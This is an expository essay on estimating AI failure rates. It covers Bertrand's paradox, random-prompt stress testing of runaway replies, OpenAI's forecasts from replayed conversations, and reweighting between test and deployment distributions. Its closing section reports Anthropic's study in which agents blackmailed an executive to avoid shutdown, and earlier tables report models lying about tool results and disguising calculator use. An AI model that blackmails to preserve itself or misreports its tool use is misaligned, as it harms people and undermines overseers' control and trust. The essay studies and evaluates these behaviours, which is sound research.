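This rules out picking the ends at random. If the ends are spread evenly around one circle, 1/3 of the chords are longer than the triangle's side. In a circle half as wide with the same centre, 48 percent of the chords made by the same straws are longer than the side of that circle's triangle. The radius method has q = 1 and the midpoint method has q = 2, so neither is ruled out.

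The last step is to move the circle. Suppose the midpoints are spread evenly over the area of one circle, and draw a second circle inside it, a tenth of its size. The answer for the small circle is 1/4 if it is at the centre and almost exactly 1/2 if it is near the edge. Only q = 1 gives the same answer wherever the small circle is, so Jaynes concluded that the answer to Bertrand's problem is 1/2.

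He and a colleague tested his prediction by standing over a five-inch circle and tossing broom straws until 128 had landed across it. The chord lengths fitted the prediction well. He explained that any other result would require the straws to fall differently on different circles, and someone who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to arrange that.

Jaynes called this indifference between problems, rather than between events. It sometimes helps with quantities like the size of a cube. Requiring the answer not to depend on scale suggests giving equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so that an edge between 0.5 and 1 cm is as likely as one between 1 and 2 cm. If the smallest cube had an edge of 0.25 cm, the probability of an edge of 1 cm or less would be 2/3, whether one used edge length, face area or volume. But van Fraassen's factory has no smallest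 cube, so there are infinitely many such ranges between 0 and 2 cm, and they can't all have the same positive probability.

Jaynes did not claim to have solved every such puzzle. In one, a mixture of wine and water is known to be at least half wine, and the problem is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The probability is 1/2 if all possible shares of wine are equally likely, and 1/3 if all possible ratios of water to wine are. Jaynes did not see how to apply his method here, and suspected that the problem leaves so much open that no answer could satisfy every requirement.

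### Straws, darts and spinners

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected that Jaynes had replaced Bertrand's question about a random chord with a question about tossed straws. Using straws at all affects the answer, though Jaynes thought the substitution harmless because he did not specify how to toss them.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows this by deriving all three of Bertrand's answers from Jaynes's own symmetries. Suppose someone throws darts instead, each with a straw that turns freely around it. When a dart lands inside the circle, the thrower turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. Moving the circle slightly then changes the chord but leaves the midpoint fixed, whereas with a tossed straw the line stays fixed and its midpoint changes. For the darts, requiring that moving the circle make no difference gives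 q = 2 and an answer of 1/4.

Drory uses a spinner to get 1/3. The experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, and walks in the direction it points until reaching the edge. There the experimenter spins again and draws a line in the new direction. The experimenter has to know where the circle is before starting, but its size can't matter because the procedure involves only angles. The problem doesn't specify which way the experimenter faces before each spin. If that makes no difference, every angle is equally likely, and the answer is 1/3.

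Tossing a straw picks a chord directly, while darts and spinners pick points from which someone must then draw the chord. Drory accepts that this difference, which could be used to defend Jaynes, may make straws seem more natural. But in another of his experiments, a stick balanced on its point at the edge of the circle falls over and marks the chord itself, and this also gives 1/3. He adds that Jaynes's calculation is strictly valid only for infinitely long straws thrown from infinitely far away.

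Drory's argument seems stronger than Jaynes's. Jaynes correctly predicted what an unskilled person tossing straws would find, but his symmetries gave a single answer only because he had already chosen straw-tossing as the way to produce chords. Bertrand himself thought the question was badly posed. On this view, "a random chord" means nothing until someone says how to produce one. The same is true of a random prompt, and of the random goals in some arguments about advanced AI.

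### How noise becomes a prompt

There are many ways to produce a random prompt. One could give every character, every word or every token the same chance, and different models divide text into different tokens. Eshra and colleagues specify their procedure exactly. Their method, RARETRAP, estimates how often a model wastes computing time by giving replies that are extremely repetitive or run to 20,000 tokens or more.

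The repetition score depends on what share of the two-token sequences in a reply are distinct, and on the same shares for three-token and four-token sequences. The score is 1 minus the product of the three shares, so a reply that never repeats a sequence scores 0. A score of 0.99 or more counts as a failure.

The prompts come from a second language model, the surrogate. Like any language model, the surrogate represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can think of as the token's position in a space with many dimensions. RARETRAP makes a prompt in four steps:

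1. Draw 200 random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. This is the Gaussian noise.
2. Treat these numbers as a point in 200 dimensions, make 40 copies of it, and rotate each copy differently. There is one copy for each token in the prompt.
3. Place the 40 points in the surrogate's embedding space, and shift and stretch them to follow the overall pattern of its token embeddings.
4. Replace each point with the nearest token, and turn the 40 tokens into text.

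In symbols, the point for position ℓ in the prompt is

e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

where z is the noise, R_ℓ is the rotation, Q places the result in the embedding space, C^(1/2) does the stretching, and μ is the average embedding. The researchers choose the rotations and Q at random once, and then keep them the same for every prompt. All the randomness after that comes from z.

Rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so no direction is more likely than another. Some tokens can still be more likely than others, because a token's probability is the share of the noise that lands closer to its embedding than to any other token's. That share depends on how the surrogate's embeddings are arranged.

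The prompts are short strings of characters from assorted scripts, with no recognisable request. Many models reply by asking what the user meant, but some replies never reach that question. One reply from a DeepSeek model included the words "I think I need to stop here" and then continued for about 18,000 more tokens. A reply from Qwen3.5-9B, one of Alibaba's models, went through more than 370 things it might offer to write, including "dragon", "faith" and "death", and rejected each in turn.

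### How thresholds make rare failures measurable

Once the measure is fixed, the failure rate is a definite number, but counting failures is a slow way to estimate it if they are rare. The researchers therefore use a series of easier targets. They start with 1,000 random prompts and set the first threshold at the length that the longest tenth of the replies reach. They keep the 100 prompts whose replies meet this threshold and look for 900 more that meet it.

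To find these, the researchers make small random changes to the 200 numbers behind a successful prompt and send the model the new prompt. If the reply still passes the threshold, they add the new prompt to the sample. If it doesn't, they count the old prompt again. The rule for making changes preserves the original bell curve, so the sample approximates what they would get by drawing random prompts and discarding those whose replies fall below the threshold. This method is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. They then raise the threshold to the length reached by the longest tenth of replies in the new sample, and repeat until at least a tenth of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.

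The failure rate is the product of the shares that pass at each stage. Take Nemotron-Nano-9B, the NVIDIA model, with Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, as the surrogate. A tenth of the random prompts got replies of at least 637 tokens. A tenth of the prompts in that group got at least 1,267. Of the prompts that passed this second threshold, 93 percent got replies of 20,000 tokens or more. The estimate is

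0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.0093

The estimate took 2,800 prompts. Direct counting would have found about 26 failures among that many random prompts, so the method's advantage here is modest, but it grows as failures get rarer. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires only 900 more prompts, whereas direct counting would need ten times as many. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3,700 prompts gave an estimate of about one in 3,000, while the same number of random prompts would be expected to produce one failure. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts cause failures, the researchers skip the thresholds and report the share directly.

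In four cases they ran the whole procedure five times and compared it with direct counting. The averages agreed within the margin of error, but some of their other results suggest that a single run can be well off. With the same surrogate, they estimated that Qwen3-14B exceeds 20,000 tokens with probability 0.0039 and 32,768 tokens with probability 0.0076. Every reply that passes the higher limit also passes the lower one, so the true probability of passing the higher limit can't be larger. For small probabilities, it therefore seems wise to ignore differences of less than about a factor of two.

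### What happens when the embeddings change

Eshra and colleagues tested eight models with two surrogates each. In one test the embeddings came from the model itself, and in the other they came from Qwen3-0.6B. Both tests used the same noise distribution, prompt length and definition of a runaway reply.

| Model tested | Failure rate and rank, own embeddings | Failure rate and rank, Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
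|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.000 (1st) | 1.000 (1st) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.995 (2nd) | 0.385 (2nd) |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.545 (3rd) | 0.0093 (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.350 (4th) | 0.160 (3rd) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 (5th) | 0.018 (5th) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.019 (6th) | 0.090 (4th) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.0039 (7th) | 0.016 (6th) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.0033 (8th) | 0.0039 (8th) |

Nemotron's rate fell by a factor of 59 and the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell by a factor of 17, while Mistral-7B's rose from 0.019 to 0.090. These changes are much too large to be sampling error. Vocabulary is probably part of the reason. Qwen3-14B has the same vocabulary as Qwen3-0.6B, and its two estimates nearly agree, while Nemotron and GPT-OSS, whose tokens are unrelated to the surrogate's, have the largest gaps.

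Another experiment resembles Bertrand's paradox even more closely. The researchers kept each model as its own surrogate, used the same 100 draws of noise twice, and changed only how they placed the noise in the embedding space. When they followed the pattern of the token embeddings, at least half of Nemotron's replies ran to the limit of 20,003 tokens. When they used a plain random projection, which ignores that pattern, 95 percent of its replies were no longer than 843 tokens. With OLMo-3-7B, the typical reply was longer under the plain projection.

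Eshra and colleagues hold that neither of Nemotron's figures is its real rate, because each surrogate defines a different quantity. Bertrand took essentially the same view of the chord, and it seems right here too, because nobody has a reason to prefer one model's embeddings to another's, just as nobody had a reason to prefer arcs to areas.

### Does the ranking of models survive?

An arbitrary measure can still be useful if everyone uses the same one. Eshra and colleagues recommend keeping the surrogate fixed when comparing models, and a developer could do the same to check whether a repair worked. The absolute numbers would mean little, but one might hope that the better model would rank higher under any measure.

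There is no guarantee of this. If models A and B have elicitation probabilities q_A(x) and q_B(x) on prompt x, the difference between their failure rates is

p_A − p_B = Σ D(x) [ q_A(x) − q_B(x) ]

If A is more likely to fail on some prompts and B on others, either can look worse, depending on the choice of D. The ranking stays the same under every measure only if one model is at least as likely to fail as the other on every prompt.

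In the table above, Nemotron drops from third-worst to seventh, and five of the 28 pairs of models swap places, four of them involving Nemotron. Each model faced different prompts in the column for the models' own embeddings, so this isn't a fair test of a shared measure, but it does show the danger of using a different measure for each model. Someone who compared the figures in that column would conclude that Nemotron is nearly 30 times as prone to runaway replies as Mistral, while on identically generated prompts its estimated rate is only about a tenth of Mistral's.

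For a fairer test one needs several models and at least two measures that they share. The paper has one such comparison between surrogates, covering two newer models:

| Failure | Surrogate | Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway reply | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0013 | 0.072 |
| Runaway reply | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0067 | 0.086 |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Extreme repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0061 | 0.00088 |

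Under both surrogates, Qwen3.8 has more runaway replies and Nemotron has more repetition, but the size of the gaps depends on the surrogate. Qwen3.8's rate of runaway replies is 55 times Nemotron's under one surrogate and 13 times under the other. Nemotron's rate of repetition is nearly the same as Qwen3.8's under Qwen3-0.6B but seven times Qwen3.8's under Qwen2.5-0.5B. This comparison is also a fairly weak test, since both surrogates are small models from the same family.

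The researchers also varied the length of the prompts for two of the original eight models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for both. DeepSeek's rate of runaway replies was higher than Qwen3-14B's at every length, but the ratio between them rose from about 13 with prompts of 20 tokens to 41 with 40 and 300 with 80. Longer prompts made DeepSeek fail more often and Qwen3-14B less often, so no length was harder for both models. Changing the amount of noise from 200 numbers to 100 or 400 also changed the ratio, but DeepSeek's rate remained higher.

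Two models with very different failure rates stayed in the same order under every shared measure the researchers tried, but the size of the difference changed. On this evidence, Qwen3-14B is less prone than DeepSeek to run on when it receives gibberish, but the figure of 41 times less prone applies only to prompts made in one particular way. The middle of the eight-model ranking is less reliable, because the rates for GPT-OSS, OLMo and Nemotron are within about a factor of two of one another under the common surrogate.

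Rates calculated under the same probability measure can still reflect different things. With Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a runaway rate of 0.013, about 39 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts sent to Claude, so Claude's rate describes the model and its filter together. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no answer.

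Eshra and colleagues suggest that a well-aligned model should rarely fail under any of these measures, which gives a developer reason to try several surrogates and worry about the worst result. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, gave runaway replies to all 200 prompts under both surrogates. By the 3/n rule, that puts its failure rate above 98.5 percent each time, and disputing the choice of embedding won't change that conclusion. But few customers send a chatbot 40 tokens of Korean, Tibetan and musical symbols, so a developer who wants to know how often customers will get a runaway reply needs to start from the conversations customers actually have.

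## Real conversations as a forecast of a new model's failures

Engineers were basing tests on real use long before chatbots existed. A telephone system can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all, so its makers have to choose. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, advised choosing by operational profile, the engineers' name for the deployment distribution. Musa (1999) later gave part of a profile for a telephone service. Answered voice calls to people without pagers made up 18 percent of its operations, unanswered ones 17 percent, and fax calls 15 percent. A tester would pick test cases in the same proportions. Musa and Ackerman argued that if the tester draws them strictly at random from the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate that customers later experience.

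With an ordinary program, as with Pai's aircraft network, the randomness comes from the inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that nobody knows exactly what users will enter next or which inputs trigger a fault, so failures occur at random as users happen upon the faults. Two people with the same program can therefore see it fail at very different rates. Their earlier *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) calls it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

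A count of known faults is a poor guide to reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A red team that finds 100 strange prompts that break a chatbot may also do less for its users than someone who fixes one common mistake.

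Zhao argues that language models, too, need a separate usage profile for each group of users. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another. Someone who asked the first sort of question nine times out of ten would get right answers 87 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for someone with the opposite mix.

### Replaying old conversations

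Nobody could write out the operational profile of a chatbot, because almost every conversation is unique. But a company that already runs one can draw samples from the profile without writing it out. OpenAI does this before releasing a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

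1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use another model to grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
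5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

In the notation used earlier, let h be a history, meaning a conversation up to the point where the model has to reply, and let q(h) be the new model's chance of misbehaving there. The forecast is

Σ D_old(h) q(h)

where D_old weights histories by how often they occur with the old model. The real rate is the same sum with D_new, the histories that occur once the new model is in use. Because the method picks messages at random, a conversation with 20 user messages is 20 times as likely to contribute as a conversation with one. The unit of exposure is therefore the reply, and the forecast doesn't give the share of conversations or users affected.

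Williams and colleagues studied four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and others involving dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. In each category, they made a forecast for each of the three models after the first. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

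### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests include sets of difficult prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4's failure rates on them look nothing like its rates in use:

| Forbidden content | Failures per 100,000 difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21,000 | 63 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 14 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 110 |
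| Hate | 5,700 | 39 |

Failures involving violence are about 1,200 times as common on the difficult prompts as in real use, and failures involving sexual content are about 60 times as common. This difference reverses which kind of failure is more common. Failures involving violence are two and a half times as common as those involving sexual content on the difficult prompts, but an eighth as common in real use.

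Difficult prompts can still be useful for comparing models, so a fairer test is whether they predict if a rate will rise or fall. In the nine categories that both methods covered, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in seven (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model's measured failure rate was zero, so the prompts could show no change and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead was much smaller, with nine of ten cases right against seven for the difficult prompts. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the difficult prompts nine.

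Across all 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation can be high partly because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives 0.87.

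The researchers' own comparison with last release's rates was no more favourable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score, so they found no support for their hypothesis that it would do better. They point out that it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But that comparison is bound to favour the simulation, because the error from assuming no change is exactly the size of the change. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

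Some individual forecasts show more clearly what the method can and can't do. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

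Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer who relied on the old rate would have had no warning of this increase. The simulation also predicted large falls in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but both went up.

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in this series of models. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and in retrospect their search of simulated replies would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

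OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The forecasts seem accurate enough to help decide which problems to examine more closely before release, but a low forecast is not sufficient reason to dismiss a problem.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs, or because users have different conversations with the new model. To separate these, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. With a perfect simulation, this self-replay would give the same failure rate as real use, apart from sampling error. The whole error then splits into two factors:

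forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

The ratio of forecast to self-replay measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The ratio of self-replay to actual measures the effect of imperfect simulation. These effects can offset each other, for example if the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation alone must therefore have lowered the rate at least eightfold. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ordinary users, and they have since corrected it.

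The conditions in which agents work are harder to reproduce. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to choose the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the model simulating the tools could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

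### Histories that the new model would not have made

Even a perfect simulation would leave the problem that the old model wrote its side of the conversations. Suppose a new model pretends to have finished a task in one reply out of 1,000. If it has already pretended once in the conversation, it keeps up the pretence in half of its replies. The old model pretended only once in 20,000 replies. Now consider the third reply in a conversation. About one history in 10,000 from the old model contains an earlier pretence, so a simulation using those histories gives a rate of

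0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00105

After release, the new model writes its own earlier replies, and about one history in 500 contains a pretence:

0.998 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.5 ≈ 0.002

The real rate is nearly twice the forecast, even though users ask for the same things and the simulation reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. The forecast can also be too high. If the old model often annoyed people and the new one rarely does, the old histories contain too many angry users.

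In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. This result and the factor of 2.5 suggest that the effect was modest from one GPT-5 model to the next in ordinary chat. The researchers warn against assuming the same when a model gains major new abilities, because people will then ask for things they never asked of the old one. The effect could also be larger for agents, because their own actions make up much of the history.

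The sample also leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic. For the chat forecasts, the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, business customers on the Enterprise plan, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through Codex, the company's coding agent, or through the API, which lets other companies build products on the models. A bank building a customer service agent through the API therefore can't assume that these failure rates apply to its agent.

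Within that slice, real conversations have further advantages over invented tests, including that they give the model few signs that it is being tested. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages.

### Public conversations and change of measure

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations without names. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had three of the GPT-5 models rewrite the last reply in each.

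The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They also predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the dishonesty categories, the researchers had let the grader read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't usually see. Without that access, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could have been chance. These results are respectable for conversations at least a year and a half old, but an outsider might still hope to correct for the difference between WildChat and current use.

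Let T be the test distribution and U the deployment distribution, and again let q(x) be the chance of failure on input x. The failure rate in use is then

p_U = Σ U(x) q(x) = Σ T(x) w(x) q(x), where w(x) = U(x) / T(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, with each result weighted by w(x). If a kind of input is three times as common in use as in testing, each failure on it counts three times. This reweighting, called a change of measure, lets an evaluator sample from one distribution and estimate a failure rate under another, as long as the test distribution gives some probability to every input that occurs in use.

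Musa and Ackerman described a simple version in 1989. Testers often avoid repeating similar cases to find faults faster. In one of their examples, this doubled the failure rate during testing, so they halved the measured rate to predict the rate in use.

For chatbots, the difficulty is that nobody knows w(x) for a particular conversation. The exact words may never have occurred before, so there is no frequency to measure. What one can do is sort conversations into kinds and compare the shares of each kind, much as Waymo weights human crash rates by area. The following figures are invented:

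| Kind of conversation | Share of public collection | Share in current use | Weight | Failures per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 10 |
| Programming | 29% | 40% | 1.38 | 50 |
| Tasks that need a web search | 1% | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |

In the public collection, the overall failure rate is

0.70 × 10 + 0.29 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 31.5 per 100,000

With the shares from current use, it is

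0.50 × 10 + 0.40 × 50 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 125 per 100,000

Reweighting has raised the estimate fourfold without any new tests, but it has also made the estimate less certain. Out of 100,000 public conversations, 1,000 would need a web search, and about ten of those would lead to a failure. After reweighting, those ten failures account for four-fifths of the estimate. A count of ten is consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 210 per 100,000, even if the other two rates are exactly right. It would be better to run more tests with web searches and give each one less weight. Zhao recommends this approach, called importance sampling, which also allows the same tests to be used to look for faults and estimate the failure rate.

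The calculation also assumes that a programming question from the public collection is as likely to cause a failure as one from current use. This could easily be false, because people in 2023 may have asked for short functions where people now paste in whole projects. Differences in formatting also matter. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning moved the accuracy of one Meta model by up to 76 percentage points.

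Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave less data in each, as with crash records when one narrows the reference class. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to track this for safety-related components such as a car's pedestrian detector. They record a separate failure rate and its uncertainty for each combination of conditions, then weight the rates by how often each combination occurs. Rain, wind and time of day, with two values each, already make eight combinations. If the system can't tell which combination it is in, it divides each new observation among the likely ones. An engineer can then see whether a low overall failure rate hides a high one in heavy rain, or hides how little data there is for heavy rain.

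### How far use can differ from testing

Sometimes an evaluator knows too little to calculate the weights but can still put a limit on them. Suppose that no context is more than L times as common in use as in testing, so that U(x) ≤ L T(x) for every x. Then

p_U = Σ U(x) q(x) ≤ Σ L T(x) q(x) = L p_T

where p_T is the failure rate under the test distribution. The inequality holds for the sums because it holds for each term, since q(x) is never negative. So the failure rate in use is at most L times the tested rate. The proof doesn't require any knowledge of which contexts cause failures.

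In the table above, the largest weight is 10, so the bound is 315 failures per 100,000. The actual rate is 125, because most kinds of conversation grew much less than tenfold or became less common. The bound is close when nearly all failures come from the contexts that have grown the most, as with the file agent from the beginning. When its company reorganises, contradictory instructions go from one context in 10,000 to one in 100, so L is 100. Its original failure rate was 1.1 in 100,000, so the bound is 110 in 100,000. The actual rate after the change is 100 in 100,000.

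An evaluator can combine this bound with the 3/n rule. If L is 10, 300,000 independent tests without a failure give an upper bound of one in 10,000 in use, instead of one in 100,000. The number of tests needed is proportional to L, so getting back to one in 100,000 would take three million tests without a failure.

The bound has a serious weakness, which is that L has to cover every context. If some context occurs in use but has no chance of occurring in testing, no finite L will do. Let ε be the share of use made up of such contexts, and let L apply to all the others. Then

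p_U ≤ L p_T + ε

The contexts that testing covers contribute at most L p_T, as before. The others contribute at most ε, which they reach if the model always fails in them.

Suppose a chatbot has a tested failure rate of one in 100,000, and then 1 percent of its traffic moves to contexts that the tests could never have included, while the rest stays the same. The upper bound on its overall failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to slightly more than one in 100. The actual rate depends on how often the chatbot fails in the new contexts. If it fails there once in 1,000 times, the overall rate about doubles, and if it fails once in ten times, the overall rate rises about a hundredfold. A developer who knows nothing about the new contexts and wants to guarantee an overall rate below two in 100,000 would have to keep them below about one in 100,000 of all traffic. More tests on the old traffic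 would not help, because they don't change the share of traffic in new contexts.

The 3/n rule accounts for contexts that are missing from the sample by chance, but not for contexts that are impossible in the test distribution. If one conversation in 100,000 involves some unusual request, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. The rule still covers such requests because they could have been sampled. It doesn't cover conversations with attachments if the evaluator removed all of those before sampling.

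### When the traffic changes

Williams and colleagues list new applications, new tools from other companies, world events and seasonal changes as reasons why past conversations may not match future ones. Littlewood and Strigini also observed in 2000 that successful office software often changes what its users do with it, so its operational profile is never stable. Similarly, a chatbot that gains the ability to book flights will soon receive many requests to do so.

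Failure rates can change a lot even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates and found that they typically varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Changes in the conversations may not be the only reason, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those months. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to allow for seasonal changes, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

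Another precaution is to keep measuring the profile after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends counting how many inputs fall into each category and recalculating the shares as new inputs arrive. Combining the counts from every running copy of a system makes the profile catch up with real use faster. But a profile based on all the counts so far can still respond slowly to change. Suppose a company has counted a million messages, of which 1 percent needed a web search, and the share then jumps to 10 percent. After another 100,000 messages, the share in the running total would still be only 1.8 percent. To notice such changes quickly, the company should also look at recent messages on their own.

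Updating the profile corrects the weights, but the failure rates for each kind of conversation can go out of date too. Zhao points out that a change to the model, its instructions, its filters or its search system can invalidate earlier results, as can a change in how the graders judge failures. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry treats any change to a program as creating a new program, whose reliability has to be shown from scratch. Establishing with 99 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes 4,600 representative tests in a row without a failure. For less than once in 100,000, it takes about 460,000. A chatbot developer who followed the industry's rule would have to repeat the tests after every change to the standing instructions.

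## Staged scenarios and models that recognise a test

Replaying old conversations can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it reveals little about situations that have hardly ever arisen. Researchers who want to know what a model would do in such a situation usually have to write it themselves. The best-known example is a 2025 study in which Anthropic looked for what it calls agentic misalignment, where an agent harms the company it works for to reach a goal or avoid being replaced.

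VentureBeat reported that the researchers tested 16 models in simulated companies, where each model could read the company's email and act without asking anyone. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle Johnson was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls 79 percent the lowest rate, but VentureBeat's range for the leading models starts at 65 percent.

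The scenario combined a threat of replacement with a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. Either one alone led to some harmful behaviour. In one variation, models still resorted to blackmail even though the replacement would have pursued the same goal as the old model.

### What the 96 percent is a probability of

Running one scenario many times estimates the elicitation probability of that one input. To get from there to a failure rate in use, let S stand for situations like the one in the scenario. Then

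P(blackmail) = P(S) × P(blackmail | S) + P(not S) × P(blackmail | not S)

The study estimated the conditional probability P(blackmail | S), meaning the probability of blackmail given S. It did not estimate P(S), and nobody seems to have a good figure for it. A 96 percent blackmail rate would add about 96 cases per billion tasks if agents met such a situation in one task out of ten million, and 9,600 if they met it in one out of 100,000.

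Even the 96 percent may hold only for situations very similar to the scenario. When the researchers added instructions not to endanger people or use private affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell to 37 percent. A real company's agent would have different instructions and emails, so deciding which situations belong in S is another reference class problem.

The high rate shows that the behaviour exists, so the failure rate is above zero under any measure that gives the scenario any weight. One case of blackmail refutes the claim that a model never blackmails anyone, but a thousand more runs of the same scenario would not show how common blackmail is.

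How the researchers found the scenario is another reason not to treat its rate as typical. A forum thread, *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, as saying that he went through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone. Claude's rate therefore comes from an input he selected because it led Claude to blackmail. This selection matters less for the other companies' models, since Lynch was surprised to find that the same prompts worked on them too.

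### The complaint of contrivance

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers often unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that elaborate scenarios can have the same effect. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. In their view, the results show that models can produce blackmail but reveal little about models' propensity for it or how often to expect it in the real world.

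They also think that menacing stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody worries if a model wavers between a dessert it was told to recommend and another it learns is better. But if it wavers between finishing a task and shutting itself down, researchers may report that it resists shutdown, although the conflict between instructions has the same form. A control experiment with a harmless story would help to distinguish resistance to shutdown from ordinary wavering between conflicting instructions.

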